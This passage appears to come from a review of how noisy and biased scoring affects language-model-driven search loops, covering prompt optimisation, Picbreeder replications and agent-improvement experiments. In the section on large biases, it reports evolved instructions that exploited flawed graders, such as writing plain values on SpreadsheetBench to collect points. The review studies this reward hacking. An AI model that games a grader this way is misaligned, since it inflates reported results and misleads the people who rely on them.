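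A loop that compares new candidates only with a fixed cutoff doesn't have the blocking problem, because it doesn't use archived scores to decide what to admit. It can still choose the wrong parents if it favours entries with high archived scores.

### Experiments on the winner's curse

Hu and Tang studied programs in which a language model rewrites its own instructions. They scored each instruction by the share of questions the model answered correctly when following it, not by a judge's rating of interestingness. The scores had random error because the number of questions was small. The same mechanism applies to any noisy rating, but the numbers below apply only to these tasks.

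In each round, the model saw its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and wrote up to four new versions of the instruction. The program scored them on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 questions, reused in every round. Under the usual rule, greedy acceptance, the best version replaced the current instruction if it scored higher. Hu and Tang measured real progress on 600 held-out questions. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

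Their model treats the measured gain of a new version as

measured gain = true gain + shared error + own error

All versions in a round share some error because the program compares them with the same current instruction on the same questions. With a fresh selection set, the shared error averages zero and the best version's measured gain is too high by

(1 − h) × σ × κ

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured gains within the round, h is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of the round's candidates in standard deviations (1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten). For the ten candidates above, this gives 0.6 × 1.58 × 1.54 = 1.46.

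Requiring a positive gain makes the overstatement worse when most changes are harmful. Suppose a version is worse than the current instruction by one standard deviation of the random error. The program accepts it only when the error favours it by more than one standard deviation, and in those cases the error averages 1.53 standard deviations.

Hu and Tang checked the model by scoring every version in some runs on the held-out questions. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of new versions were better than the instruction they would replace. With 16 selection questions, the winner's real advantage over the average version in its round was 1% to 51% of its measured advantage. The model predicted these ratios well, with an average error of 0.064 using bell curves and 0.034 using the actual distribution of effects.

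The prediction was also accurate on average in ordinary runs. For versions accepted in the first round with 16 questions, measured gains were 9.1 points too high on average, against a predicted 9.0. But the prediction was far off in some individual settings. For one model on TREC, measured gains were 1.9 points too high, against a predicted 5.9. Each setting contributed only four to six accepted versions, so chance may explain some of the mismatch.

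The overstatement was smaller in later rounds. When a new version replaced one that the program had already selected on the same 16 questions, its gain was overstated by 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 that the model for fresh questions would give. Hu and Tang suggest that this happens because a new version has to beat the current instruction's score, which luck has already inflated. They call this lock-in. The pattern fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since new versions may also share some of the old one's luck.

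In the main experiment, Hu and Tang fixed their hypotheses in advance and ran four combinations of model and task eight times each.

- With 16 selection questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on held-out questions. With 256, the difference was 1 to 5 points.
- On TREC, a larger selection set also led to more real progress. The smaller model gained 13.7 points with 16 questions and 24.2 with 256, and the larger model gained 14.0 and 20.4.
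- On GSM8K, real progress did not clearly depend on the number of questions.
- On Banking77 with 16 questions, the score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6, a drop small enough to be chance.

A program could guard against false improvements by requiring a larger gain before it accepts a change. If the errors are independent, the best threshold for a single decision is

−μ × e² ÷ s²

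where μ is the average true effect of a proposed change, s the standard deviation of true effects and e that of the random error. If changes lower accuracy by 5 points on average, with s = 5 and e = 8, the program should require a measured gain of 12.8 points. Hu and Tang estimated μ and s from earlier runs on the same task. On single decisions with 16 fresh questions, the resulting rule did 0.77 points better than greedy acceptance, mainly because it accepted a change in 8% of cases instead of 44%.

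But this advantage disappeared in complete runs that reused the same 16 questions. The calibrated rule ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance. Choosing the best version on half the questions and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 points below. Neither average difference was statistically significant. A conventional significance test accepted so few changes that it missed 7.4 and 12.3 points of progress on TREC. Lock-in may explain these results, because a program that is already too cautious gains little from a stricter rule.

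Drawing new questions every round avoids lock-in, but it didn't help in the one setting Hu and Tang tried. With new questions, the program accepted twice as many changes but gained 14.4 points instead of 21.3. This is weak evidence against fresh ratings, because each version had only three runs and the fresh-question runs had fewer usable candidates. But it fits the earlier example in which a noisy judge keeps accepting harmful changes.

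The overstatement also appeared in GEPA and MIPROv2, two programs that improve instructions. With 16 questions, GEPA's selection score on TREC showed a gain of 38.8 points, while the real gain was 19.2. Using 256 questions removed the overstatement but didn't increase the real gain, because GEPA had less of its budget left for new candidates. MIPROv2, which worked with almost the same set of candidates at both sizes, gained 5.8 points on TREC with 16 questions and 11.4 with 256. More careful rating therefore helps most clearly when it doesn't reduce the amount of search.

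Hu and Tang recommend reporting progress by scoring the first and current instructions on questions that the program never used for selection. For programs with 16 selection questions, testing both instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. In an open-ended loop, rating a sample from the archive again would similarly remove the luck in the stored scores, but new ratings from the same judge would still contain its systematic errors.

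### Noise as a temperature

Li asks where a search ends up if it rates both candidates again at every comparison. The program keeps one current candidate. A language model changes it, the program scores both versions, and the new version replaces the current one if it scores higher. Random error in the scores occasionally lets a worse version win, much as heat lets a particle move to a state of higher energy. Larger errors therefore correspond to a higher temperature, and worse versions win more often.

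The result needs an assumption about the changes. If the program accepted every change, it would eventually settle into a stable mixture of good and bad candidates, and Li assumes that it would then move from any candidate A to any candidate B as often as from B to A. With selection, the long-run share of time it spends at a candidate is proportional to

share without selection × e^(β × worth)

where β measures how strict the selection is. This is exact for one particular shape of random error. For errors that follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, it is an approximation for small changes, with

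β = 1.128 ÷ σ

At reliability 0.4, σ is 1.22 and β is 0.92. If two candidates are equally common without selection and one is worth 1 more than the other, the program spends about 2.5 times as long at the better one. Averaging four independent ratings halves σ and doubles β, which raises the ratio to about 6.3.

This search levels off when harmful changes cancel the progress from selection. If worth without selection has a standard deviation of 1, the long-run average is β above the unselected mean, or 0.92 in this example. The model with ten candidates per round never levels off because it assumes that children are on average as good as their parent, however good the parent is.

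A developer could in principle predict this level without running the search, by letting a model make changes with no selection and measuring how quality varies. Li tested such predictions mainly on programs for bin packing, which fit items of different sizes into as few bins as possible. Two Claude models proposed the changes, and the random error came from scoring programs on 1, 4, 16 or 64 sample problems. Li recorded each prediction before its search began. Li measured quality as efficiency, which is much better defined than interest.

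Quality after 150 steps rose with the number of sample problems in six of seven settings, including one with route-planning programs. This supports the basic idea that noise weakens selection, but any theory of noisy selection would predict it. The predicted levels were wrong. Bin-packing searches achieved 62% to 88% of the predicted improvement over unselected changes when the models edited the existing program, and 109% to 119% when the models wrote a new one each time.

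Li then noticed that searches fell further short of the predicted improvement when a new program's quality depended more on its parent's. A test on two new settings confirmed this trend. The search achieved 119% of the predicted improvement with almost no correlation between parent and child, and 62% with a correlation of 0.88. The exact relationship was less certain, because one of the two results no longer passed after Li corrected the error estimate.

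Li also tested whether the searches had not had enough time. Some were started from a very good program, whose quality should have drifted down to the predicted level and stayed there. In all four cases, quality was clearly below that level after 300 steps.

That starting program had come from a search, so Li compared twelve starting programs of nearly equal true quality. Six had won comparisons in earlier searches, and six came from unselected changes. After 100 to 150 steps, the previously selected programs had lost 0.0019 in quality and the others 0.0003, on a scale where most results lay between 0.94 and 0.96. The main test, which covered the first 50 steps, showed no clear difference, and after 300 steps the difference only narrowly passed the test. If the difference is real, one of two equally good archive entries can be a worse starting point for further search. But Li did not assign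 the programs' origins at random, so something other than selection may explain the difference.

The method also failed on instructions for a letter-counting task, where searches that used small edits reached an accuracy of 0.756, far above the predicted 0.474. The prediction was probably too low because the unselected changes were still making the instructions worse when Li measured them. The formula explains why noise lowers the level a search reaches, but a developer can't rely on it to calculate that level.

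### Fresh or stored scores in earlier theory

Researchers studied the choice between fresh and stored scores long before language models were used as judges. *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (2013) notes that repeated evaluation seems likely to smooth out noise but takes more time, so it was unclear whether it was useful. Li reports that Arnold and Beyer had analysed fresh ratings of the parent in an idealised problem where the search looks for the lowest point of a bowl. Beyer's theory also gives how far from that point such a search stops getting closer, a plateau comparable to Li's.

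*Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) proves that simple searches can do much better when they keep a parent's stored score instead of re-rating it, even when a constant fraction of the scores are wrong. Re-rating can make the parent look worse than it is, so that a worse child easily replaces it. This matters most near the best solution, where nearly every change is for the worse. With stored scores, a parent whose score is too high causes less trouble because the search can usually find a nearby candidate that deserves that score.

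That last condition may not hold when a model rates how interesting ideas are. If a dull idea gets 10 out of 10 by luck, no later idea can score higher, however good it is. Storing scores is therefore riskier on a short scale, unless the program rates top entries again or lets new ideas with equal scores replace them.

Li's results are also mixed. In simulations, stored scores led to better candidates than fresh scores did. When random error was as large as the spread of new candidates, the true worth after 8,192 evaluations was 3.52 with stored scores and 1.14 with fresh ones. In a preliminary bin-packing experiment, stored scores had no advantage within 400 evaluations. When each score was based on one sample problem, searches using stored scores accepted no new programs in the second half of the run, while those using fresh scores accepted 7.8 on average. Li suggests that fresh scoring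 benefited from testing the two programs being compared on the same sample problems, so that a hard problem counted equally against both.

### Wrong admissions

In a loop that keeps every candidate the judge accepts, the share of the archive that is interesting matters most. Suppose 10% of candidates are interesting, and the judge accepts 80% of those and 20% of the rest. Of 1,000 candidates, it accepts 80 interesting ones and 180 dull ones, so 31% of the archive is interesting. The judge is right 80% of the time, but most of the archive is dull because 90% of the candidates are.

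A majority of three independent votes would accept 89.6% of interesting candidates and 10.4% of dull ones, which would raise the interesting share to 49%. Requiring all three votes would raise it to 88%, but the loop would then reject about half of the interesting candidates.

These gains depend on independent errors. If the judge makes the same mistakes every time, the interesting share stays at 31% however many votes are taken. A mix of repeated and random errors is more realistic. Suppose the judge always misjudges 10% of interesting candidates and 10% of uninteresting ones, and makes enough random errors on the rest to be wrong 20% of the time overall. Taking the majority of three votes then raises the interesting share to 42%, and adding more votes can't raise it above 50%.

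Admission errors also affect later candidates, because the generator works from the archive. Suppose an interesting parent has an interesting child 25% of the time and a dull parent does 5% of the time, and each round draws its parents at random from the candidates admitted in the previous round. With single votes, the share of admitted candidates that are interesting rises from 31% and settles at about 36%. With three independent votes, it rises from 49% to about 66%. Better judging has a larger effect over many rounds than in one because it also improves the parents. The errors don't keep growing from round to round in this model, because every new candidate is judged the same way and dull parents sometimes have interesting children.

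### Errors that descendants inherit

In their survey *Evolutionary Optimization in Uncertain Environments*, Jin and Branke (2005) treat noisy and approximate scores as separate problems. A language model's ratings are both noisy and approximate, and a systematic error can build up over generations if it favours a trait that candidates pass on.

Self-preference is an example. Take the earlier case of a judge whose small bonus for its own model family wins that family 58% of contests between equally good candidates. Suppose two families each start with half of a large archive, and each generator develops only its own family's entries. To fill each place in the next archive, the program draws two entries at random and the judge chooses between their descendants. If p is the favoured family's share, its share in the next round is

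p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.58

The first term covers contests within the family, and the second covers contests between families. The family's share rises from 50% to 54% after one round, 69% after five, 84% after ten and 97% after 20. A bias that is barely noticeable in a single contest can therefore nearly eliminate a family whose candidates are just as good.

Averaging repeated ratings speeds this up. With nine ratings per candidate, the win rate is 74%, and the favoured family has 94% of the archive after five rounds and more than 99% after ten. The other family loses ground even if its candidates are better, as long as their advantage is smaller than the judge's bonus.

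The program can stop candidates from inheriting their parent's generator family by choosing a generator at random for each new candidate. The favoured family would then supply half of the candidates and win 54% of the places in every round, so its share would not keep growing. This fails to the extent that a generator imitates the style of the entries it is given, because candidates then inherit the style instead.

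Length can build up in the same way, since a generator that sees long examples tends to write long candidates. In the earlier loop, which keeps the best of ten, true worth accounts for 40% of the variance in ratings. If a length bonus accounts for another 10%, random error accounts for the rest, and length is unrelated to worth, the average length rises by 0.49 standard deviations per round when children inherit it fully. Descriptions that start at an average of 120 words, with a standard deviation of 30, would average about 266 words after ten rounds. Worth still rises by 0.97 standard deviations per round, so the loop appears to be working even as the descriptions in its archive get longer.

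Position bias doesn't build up like this if the program shuffles the candidates. A candidate that wins because it came first can't pass that position on to its descendants, which are equally likely to come first or second. But if the program always lists descendants of older entries first, those descendants inherit the advantage.

Chance alone can also shift the balance between equally good families. With 100 entries and no bias, a family's share after ten rounds typically differs from 50% by about 15 percentage points. A single run in which one family or style takes over is therefore weak evidence that the judge is biased. If the same family or style gains in most of several separate runs, bias or a real difference in quality is a more likely cause than chance.

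## Experiments that vary noise inside a running loop

The predictions above for open-ended loops come from simple models with invented numbers. To test them, researchers would need to run a complete loop, vary only the amount of error, and examine the resulting archive. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) have come closest, in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*. They rebuilt Picbreeder, a website where people evolved pictures together, with a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) in place of the visitors. They then replaced some of the model's choices with random ones.

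### Picbreeder without people

The website Picbreeder ran from 2008 until about 2016. A small neural network drew each picture by calculating a colour for every point from its coordinates, and random changes to the network produced variants. A visitor picked the variants they liked, the site bred new ones from them, and after some rounds the visitor published a result that others could continue from. The site set no goal, but its archive came to include recognisable faces, cars and skulls.

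Earle and colleagues copied these rules and used Gemini 2.5 Pro as their standard model. Each session has three stages:

1. **Branching.** The program shows the model 100 pictures from the archive, 20 each from the top-rated, the best recent, the most often continued, the newest and a random draw. The model continues from one of them or starts from random networks.
2. **Selection.** The program shows 15 variants, and the model picks one or more as parents of the next 15.
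3. **Publication.** In the 20th generation, the model has to publish one picture.

After every five publications, a fresh copy of the model rates a sample of the archive from 1 to 5. These ratings determine which pictures later sessions see as top-rated. Each run has 2,000 sessions, and each session produces one picture. Each setting had six runs with different random seeds. The researchers fixed the session length because when the model could choose it, the model published almost at once and often shared trivial variations.

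The prompt asks for pictures that "resemble familiar real-world objects", so the model was not judging interestingness. Every session also adds a picture to the archive, however poor, so there is no admission decision in the usual sense. The experiment therefore shows how errors in choosing parents affect an archive, but not how errors in rejecting candidates do.

Four measures describe the final archive. Semantic recall measures how closely the archive's pictures match 1,824 object names, using the best match for each name. For visual coverage, a program picks 100 pictures that are as different from each other as possible, then measures how far the most distant remaining picture is from the nearest of those 100. A larger distance means a more varied archive. Semantic coverage does the same with one-sentence captions of the pictures. Tree balance describes the archive's family tree and is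 low when most pictures descend from a few ancestors.

### Random choices during selection

At each selection step, the program had a fixed probability of ignoring the model. When it did, it usually picked one parent at random. It sometimes also changed a setting, such as how much the next variants would differ from their parent.

| Random share of selections | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
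|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| 5% | 0.086 | 0.619 | 0.702 | 0.246 |
| 25% | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| 50% | 0.085 | 0.633 | 0.709 | 0.260 |
| 75% | 0.084 | 0.639 | 0.706 | 0.303 |
| 100% | 0.082 | 0.610 | 0.700 | 0.275 |
| All decisions random | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| Human archive | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |

When 25% of selections were random, about five choices in each session did not depend on the pictures. Recall barely changed, going from 0.087 to 0.088, a difference no larger than the standard error of either average. Semantic coverage rose from 0.696 to 0.717. This increase is about 3.7 times the standard error of the difference and closes roughly 60% of the gap to the human archive. It is probably slightly overestimated, because 25% was the best of five noise levels.

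Without noise, the archives contained dozens of near-copies of the same shapes, such as foxes and fishbones. Moderate noise reduced this repetition, but high noise made the pictures less sharp and harder to recognise. When all selections were random, recall fell to 0.082 and both kinds of coverage returned to about their starting level. In these runs, the model still chose where to branch and rated the archive, and Earle and colleagues found a few recognisable forms.

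Despite the noise, the model kept branching from the same pictures and seldom started afresh, so tree balance was far below the human value. Even with fully random selection, tree balance was only 0.275, statistically indistinguishable from the 0.235 without noise. The pictures looked more varied but were still closely related. Earle and colleagues describe this as stubborn favouritism and suggest that it could stop such models from driving an open-ended search.

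However, the experiment didn't add noise to branching, so the result shows only that more varied pictures don't fix the favouritism. Random branching combined with careful selection might fix it. The display may also reinforce favourites, because 20 of the 100 pictures shown are the ones continued most often. This can't fully explain the favouritism, since the original website had a similar category and its human users spread their choices more evenly.

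### Memory and personality

The researchers also varied how many earlier steps of a session the model could see and how many personalities it could be given. Another language model wrote the personalities, up to 1,000 one-line traits such as a love of overlapping bird feathers, and each session drew one at random.

| Setting | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
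|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier steps | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
| 1 earlier step (standard) | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| 2 earlier steps | 0.083 | 0.583 | 0.675 | 0.339 |
| 10 earlier steps | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.331 |
| Whole session | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.350 |
| 10 personalities | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.373 |
| 100 personalities | 0.089 | 0.659 | 0.710 | 0.473 |
| 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |

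Memory affected visual coverage more than noise did. Without memory, the model kept publishing duplicates and coverage fell by 0.087, more than three times as much as it rose when 25% of selections were random. Coverage didn't improve steadily with more memory. When the model saw ten earlier steps, several runs filled up with near-identical pictures of soda cans from above. Coverage recovered when the model saw the whole session, but the prompt in that setting also told it to explain how its picture differed from the archive and not to publish anything "redundant or boring", which may have caused the recovery.

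Personalities are closer to bias than to noise. A model with a taste for feathers favors them for all 20 generations, whereas random selections push in a new direction each time and partly cancel out. The taste changes from session to session, so none dominates the run. This may be why 1,000 personalities raised semantic coverage by 0.038 without lowering recall, while random selections never raised coverage by more than 0.021. Ten personalities were too few, because each kept to its own part of the archive, and one looking for terracotta red published many almost identical red squares.

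The semantic coverage of 0.734 is slightly above the human archive's 0.730, but this doesn't show that the model matched people. Between 10% and 20% of the pictures in the archives with many personalities were unreadable grey patterns, which were almost absent elsewhere. To reach a given coverage score, an archive needs only 101 pictures that are all at least that far apart, or about 5% of an archive of 2,000. A few hundred such patterns with unrelated captions could therefore produce a high score whatever the rest of the archive looked like.

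### Why random selection is not misrating

Random selection is equally likely to pick any candidate, whereas a judge with random error usually confuses candidates of similar worth. In the earlier model of a loop that keeps the best candidate in each round, a perfect judge achieves 75% of its possible gain if 25% of its choices are replaced at random. A judge with a reliability of 0.56 achieves the same average gain, because √0.56 is about 0.75. But with 15 candidates per round, the random replacements pick a candidate more than one standard deviation below average in about 4% of rounds, compared with only about 0.1% for the unreliable judge. Misrating may therefore spoil fewer good pictures than the Picbreeder noise did, and add less variety.

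The experiment didn't vary systematic error in a controlled way either. It didn't, for example, add a known bonus to the scores of bright pictures and track its effect through the generations. The model did all the rating, so the experiment didn't test what happens when wrong scores stay on record.

The measures also depend on models. Gemini 2.5 Pro both selected the pictures and wrote the captions used to calculate semantic coverage, so it could misread a picture the same way both times. Pictures of familiar objects raise semantic recall, but a striking abstract picture adds little to it. Earle and colleagues considered the human archive more evocative than any of the model's, but this was their own impression, and they call for studies with human judges.

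### Less noise in loops with a task score

Loops that improve performance on a task are easier to check, because researchers can measure the final result many times. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) used such loops to test whether less noisy evaluation leads to larger gains over many rounds. In each loop, a program tries to improve an AI agent by rewriting its prompts, written advice or supporting software. An agent here is a language model that carries out tasks in several steps. It may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so a score based on single attempts is noisy.

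The direct test used SkillOpt-Lite, a program that rewrites a document of advice, in 16 independent runs of up to eight rounds. The program normally scores each new version on one attempt per validation task. Averaging 16 attempts per task instead raised the mean final score on separate test tasks from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best run's score from 64.8% to 72.7%. Reducing noise in the scores therefore improved the results, but it took 16 times as many validation attempts.

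The average improvement is less certain than the increase in the best score might suggest. If final scores follow a bell curve, the best of 16 runs should be about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. The reported scores then imply standard deviations of about 1.9 points with single attempts and 4.7 with averaging. With 16 runs of each kind, the 3-point difference in means would be about 2.4 standard errors, so the improvement is probably real, but its true size could be much smaller or larger.

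The noisy runs stalled within four rounds because of the lock-in that Hu and Tang suspected. Ordinary versions occasionally set records as high as 80% by luck. Averaging removed most of these false records, but it also made the program less likely to replace a strong version.

Zeng and colleagues also re-scored every version from 32 ordinary runs of SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks with automatic pass-or-fail tests. The scores the programs had used rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points over the runs. The new scores, based on eight new attempts per task, changed by between −3.2 and +0.4 points. The true scores of separate runs of the same program also diverged, until they typically differed from the average by 2 to 5 points.

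The candidates were hard to tell apart because most real differences were small. In a set of 100 documents of advice, a single attempt identified the better of two documents 49.7% of the time, no better than guessing. Language models that read the record of the attempt, without learning whether it had succeeded, were right 45% to 49% of the time. Some documents were still better than others. In another set of 100, choosing the best document for each task gave an estimated success rate of 61.8%, compared with 58.4% if the documents had been equally good and had differed only by luck.

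### A large bias gets through the noise

A large flaw in the scoring remains detectable even when noise hides small improvements. Zeng and colleagues examined the biggest gains they could find on 12 benchmarks and picked out the one instruction that seemed most responsible for each. Adding just that sentence to the original prompt reproduced a median of 90% of the gain. Many of these sentences exploited the scoring method, and when the researchers repaired it, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

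The released scoring program for SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet tasks, treated formulas as empty cells, so an agent could gain about 30 points by writing plain values instead. All eight SkillOpt-Lite runs with GPT-5.4 nano found this strategy. After the repair, writing values was still worth about 6 points because the program couldn't calculate some formulas, but only 2 of 12 newly evolved documents included this strategy. On a validation set of 39 tasks, 6 points is only two or three tasks, which is hard to distinguish from luck.

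These results fit the earlier prediction that a systematic scoring error builds up when candidates can inherit the traits it favors. They also suggest that selection in a noisy loop picks up large biases first. If a judge adds many points for fashionable vocabulary and few for a better idea, the vocabulary will be easier to select for.

### Two weaker tests

In *Feedback Over Form*, McAndrews (2026) evolved systems in which small language models write a program, run it and correct the errors. The search scored each of 20 systems once per generation on 25 programming problems, so one lucky solution added 4 percentage points. He later ran four systems five times each on all 164 problems, and they averaged 5% to 7% below their original single-run scores. The search with the best score during evolution, 22 out of 25, produced a system that averaged 93.8 out of 164, while a search that reached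 only 21 produced one that averaged 98.2.

McAndrews concludes that the search selects systems that scored well by luck, which is plausible but can't be the only reason for the inflated scores. Three of the four systems had not come from the search, and their scores fell by similar amounts. All four single scores were also 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations above the later averages, which chance would rarely produce. Some unnoticed difference between the first runs and the later ones may have contributed. The winner of a search run without random sampling averaged only 89.8, but the final test switched sampling back on, so this result doesn't show whether less noise helped.

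Abhyankar, Kabra and colleagues (2025), in *LLEMA*, tested the effect of missing scores. In their loop, a language model proposes new materials, such as semiconductors, and other models predict any properties that are missing from a database of known materials. With the prediction models, 25% to 30% of proposals met all the requirements, compared with fewer than 5% without them. Approximate scores were much better than none for unfamiliar candidates. But the same prediction models normally help decide which proposals count as successes, so an error they repeat could raise the success rate rather than lower it.

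### Variety and maximum

Noise can help a search for variety by sometimes overriding the judge's usual choice. Suppose a judge steers 90% of sessions to one kind of picture and spreads the rest evenly over nine other kinds. Twenty sessions then produce 2.8 different kinds on average. If 25% of sessions instead end in a kind drawn at random from all ten, the average rises to 5.4. The archive loses some pictures of the most common kind, but those extra copies would have added almost no variety.

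A search for a maximum has to build each improvement on the last one. If a record needs ten good choices in a row and any random choice ruins the attempt, a loop with 25% random choices succeeds only about 6% of the time (0.75 to the power of 10). Real searches tolerate random choices better, and a random step can even help a search that is stuck on a mediocre candidate. But the SkillOpt-Lite runs show that a lucky score can also cause a search to get stuck.

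Variety also depends on several good selections in a row. Evolving a recognisable image of a car takes many generations of careful selection, and a loop that selects entirely at random produces mostly abstract patterns that resemble each other. This may be why coverage in the Picbreeder runs was highest with moderate noise.

A developer can add variety by choosing parents at random or giving the generator different personalities, while still judging carefully what enters the archive. This avoids the dull candidates that an unreliable judge would admit by mistake.

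### The missing experiment

No study here has run one open-ended loop with judges of known reliability and known bias and then asked people whether the archive was interesting. Researchers could build such judges from a single model by averaging many of its ratings into a reference score and then adding errors of a chosen size:

rating = reference score + bonus for a chosen trait + random error

Researchers could add random error to the ratings to give reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.9, and test each level with and without a bonus of 0.3 standard deviations for every extra 100 words. That makes four conditions, and a fifth would admit candidates at random. The generator, prompts, number of candidates and rule for choosing parents would stay the same. Every condition should admit the same share of candidates, because noisier ratings are more spread out and more of them would pass a high fixed cutoff.

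Six runs per condition would probably be too few. In the standard Picbreeder setting, the standard deviation of semantic coverage between runs was about 0.01. Detecting a difference of 0.01 four times out of five would take about 16 runs per condition, by the formula Zeng and colleagues use to compare methods. Earle and colleagues estimate that a run with full memory and about 10,000 pictures costs around $10,000. At that rate, 80 runs of 2,000 pictures would cost about $160,000, slightly more than the $150,000 they had already spent on their project. A loop that writes short research ideas might be much cheaper.

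Several people competent in the field would then rate each entry in a random sample from every archive, without knowing which judge had produced it. The analysis should compare averages for whole runs, because entries from one archive share ancestors and so aren't independent. Raters should also mark entries that repeat the same idea, so that 50 versions of one good idea don't count as 50 successes.

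The samples should come from several points in each run. If the earlier models are right, random error will slow progress from the start, and the length bonus will make descriptions longer in each later sample.
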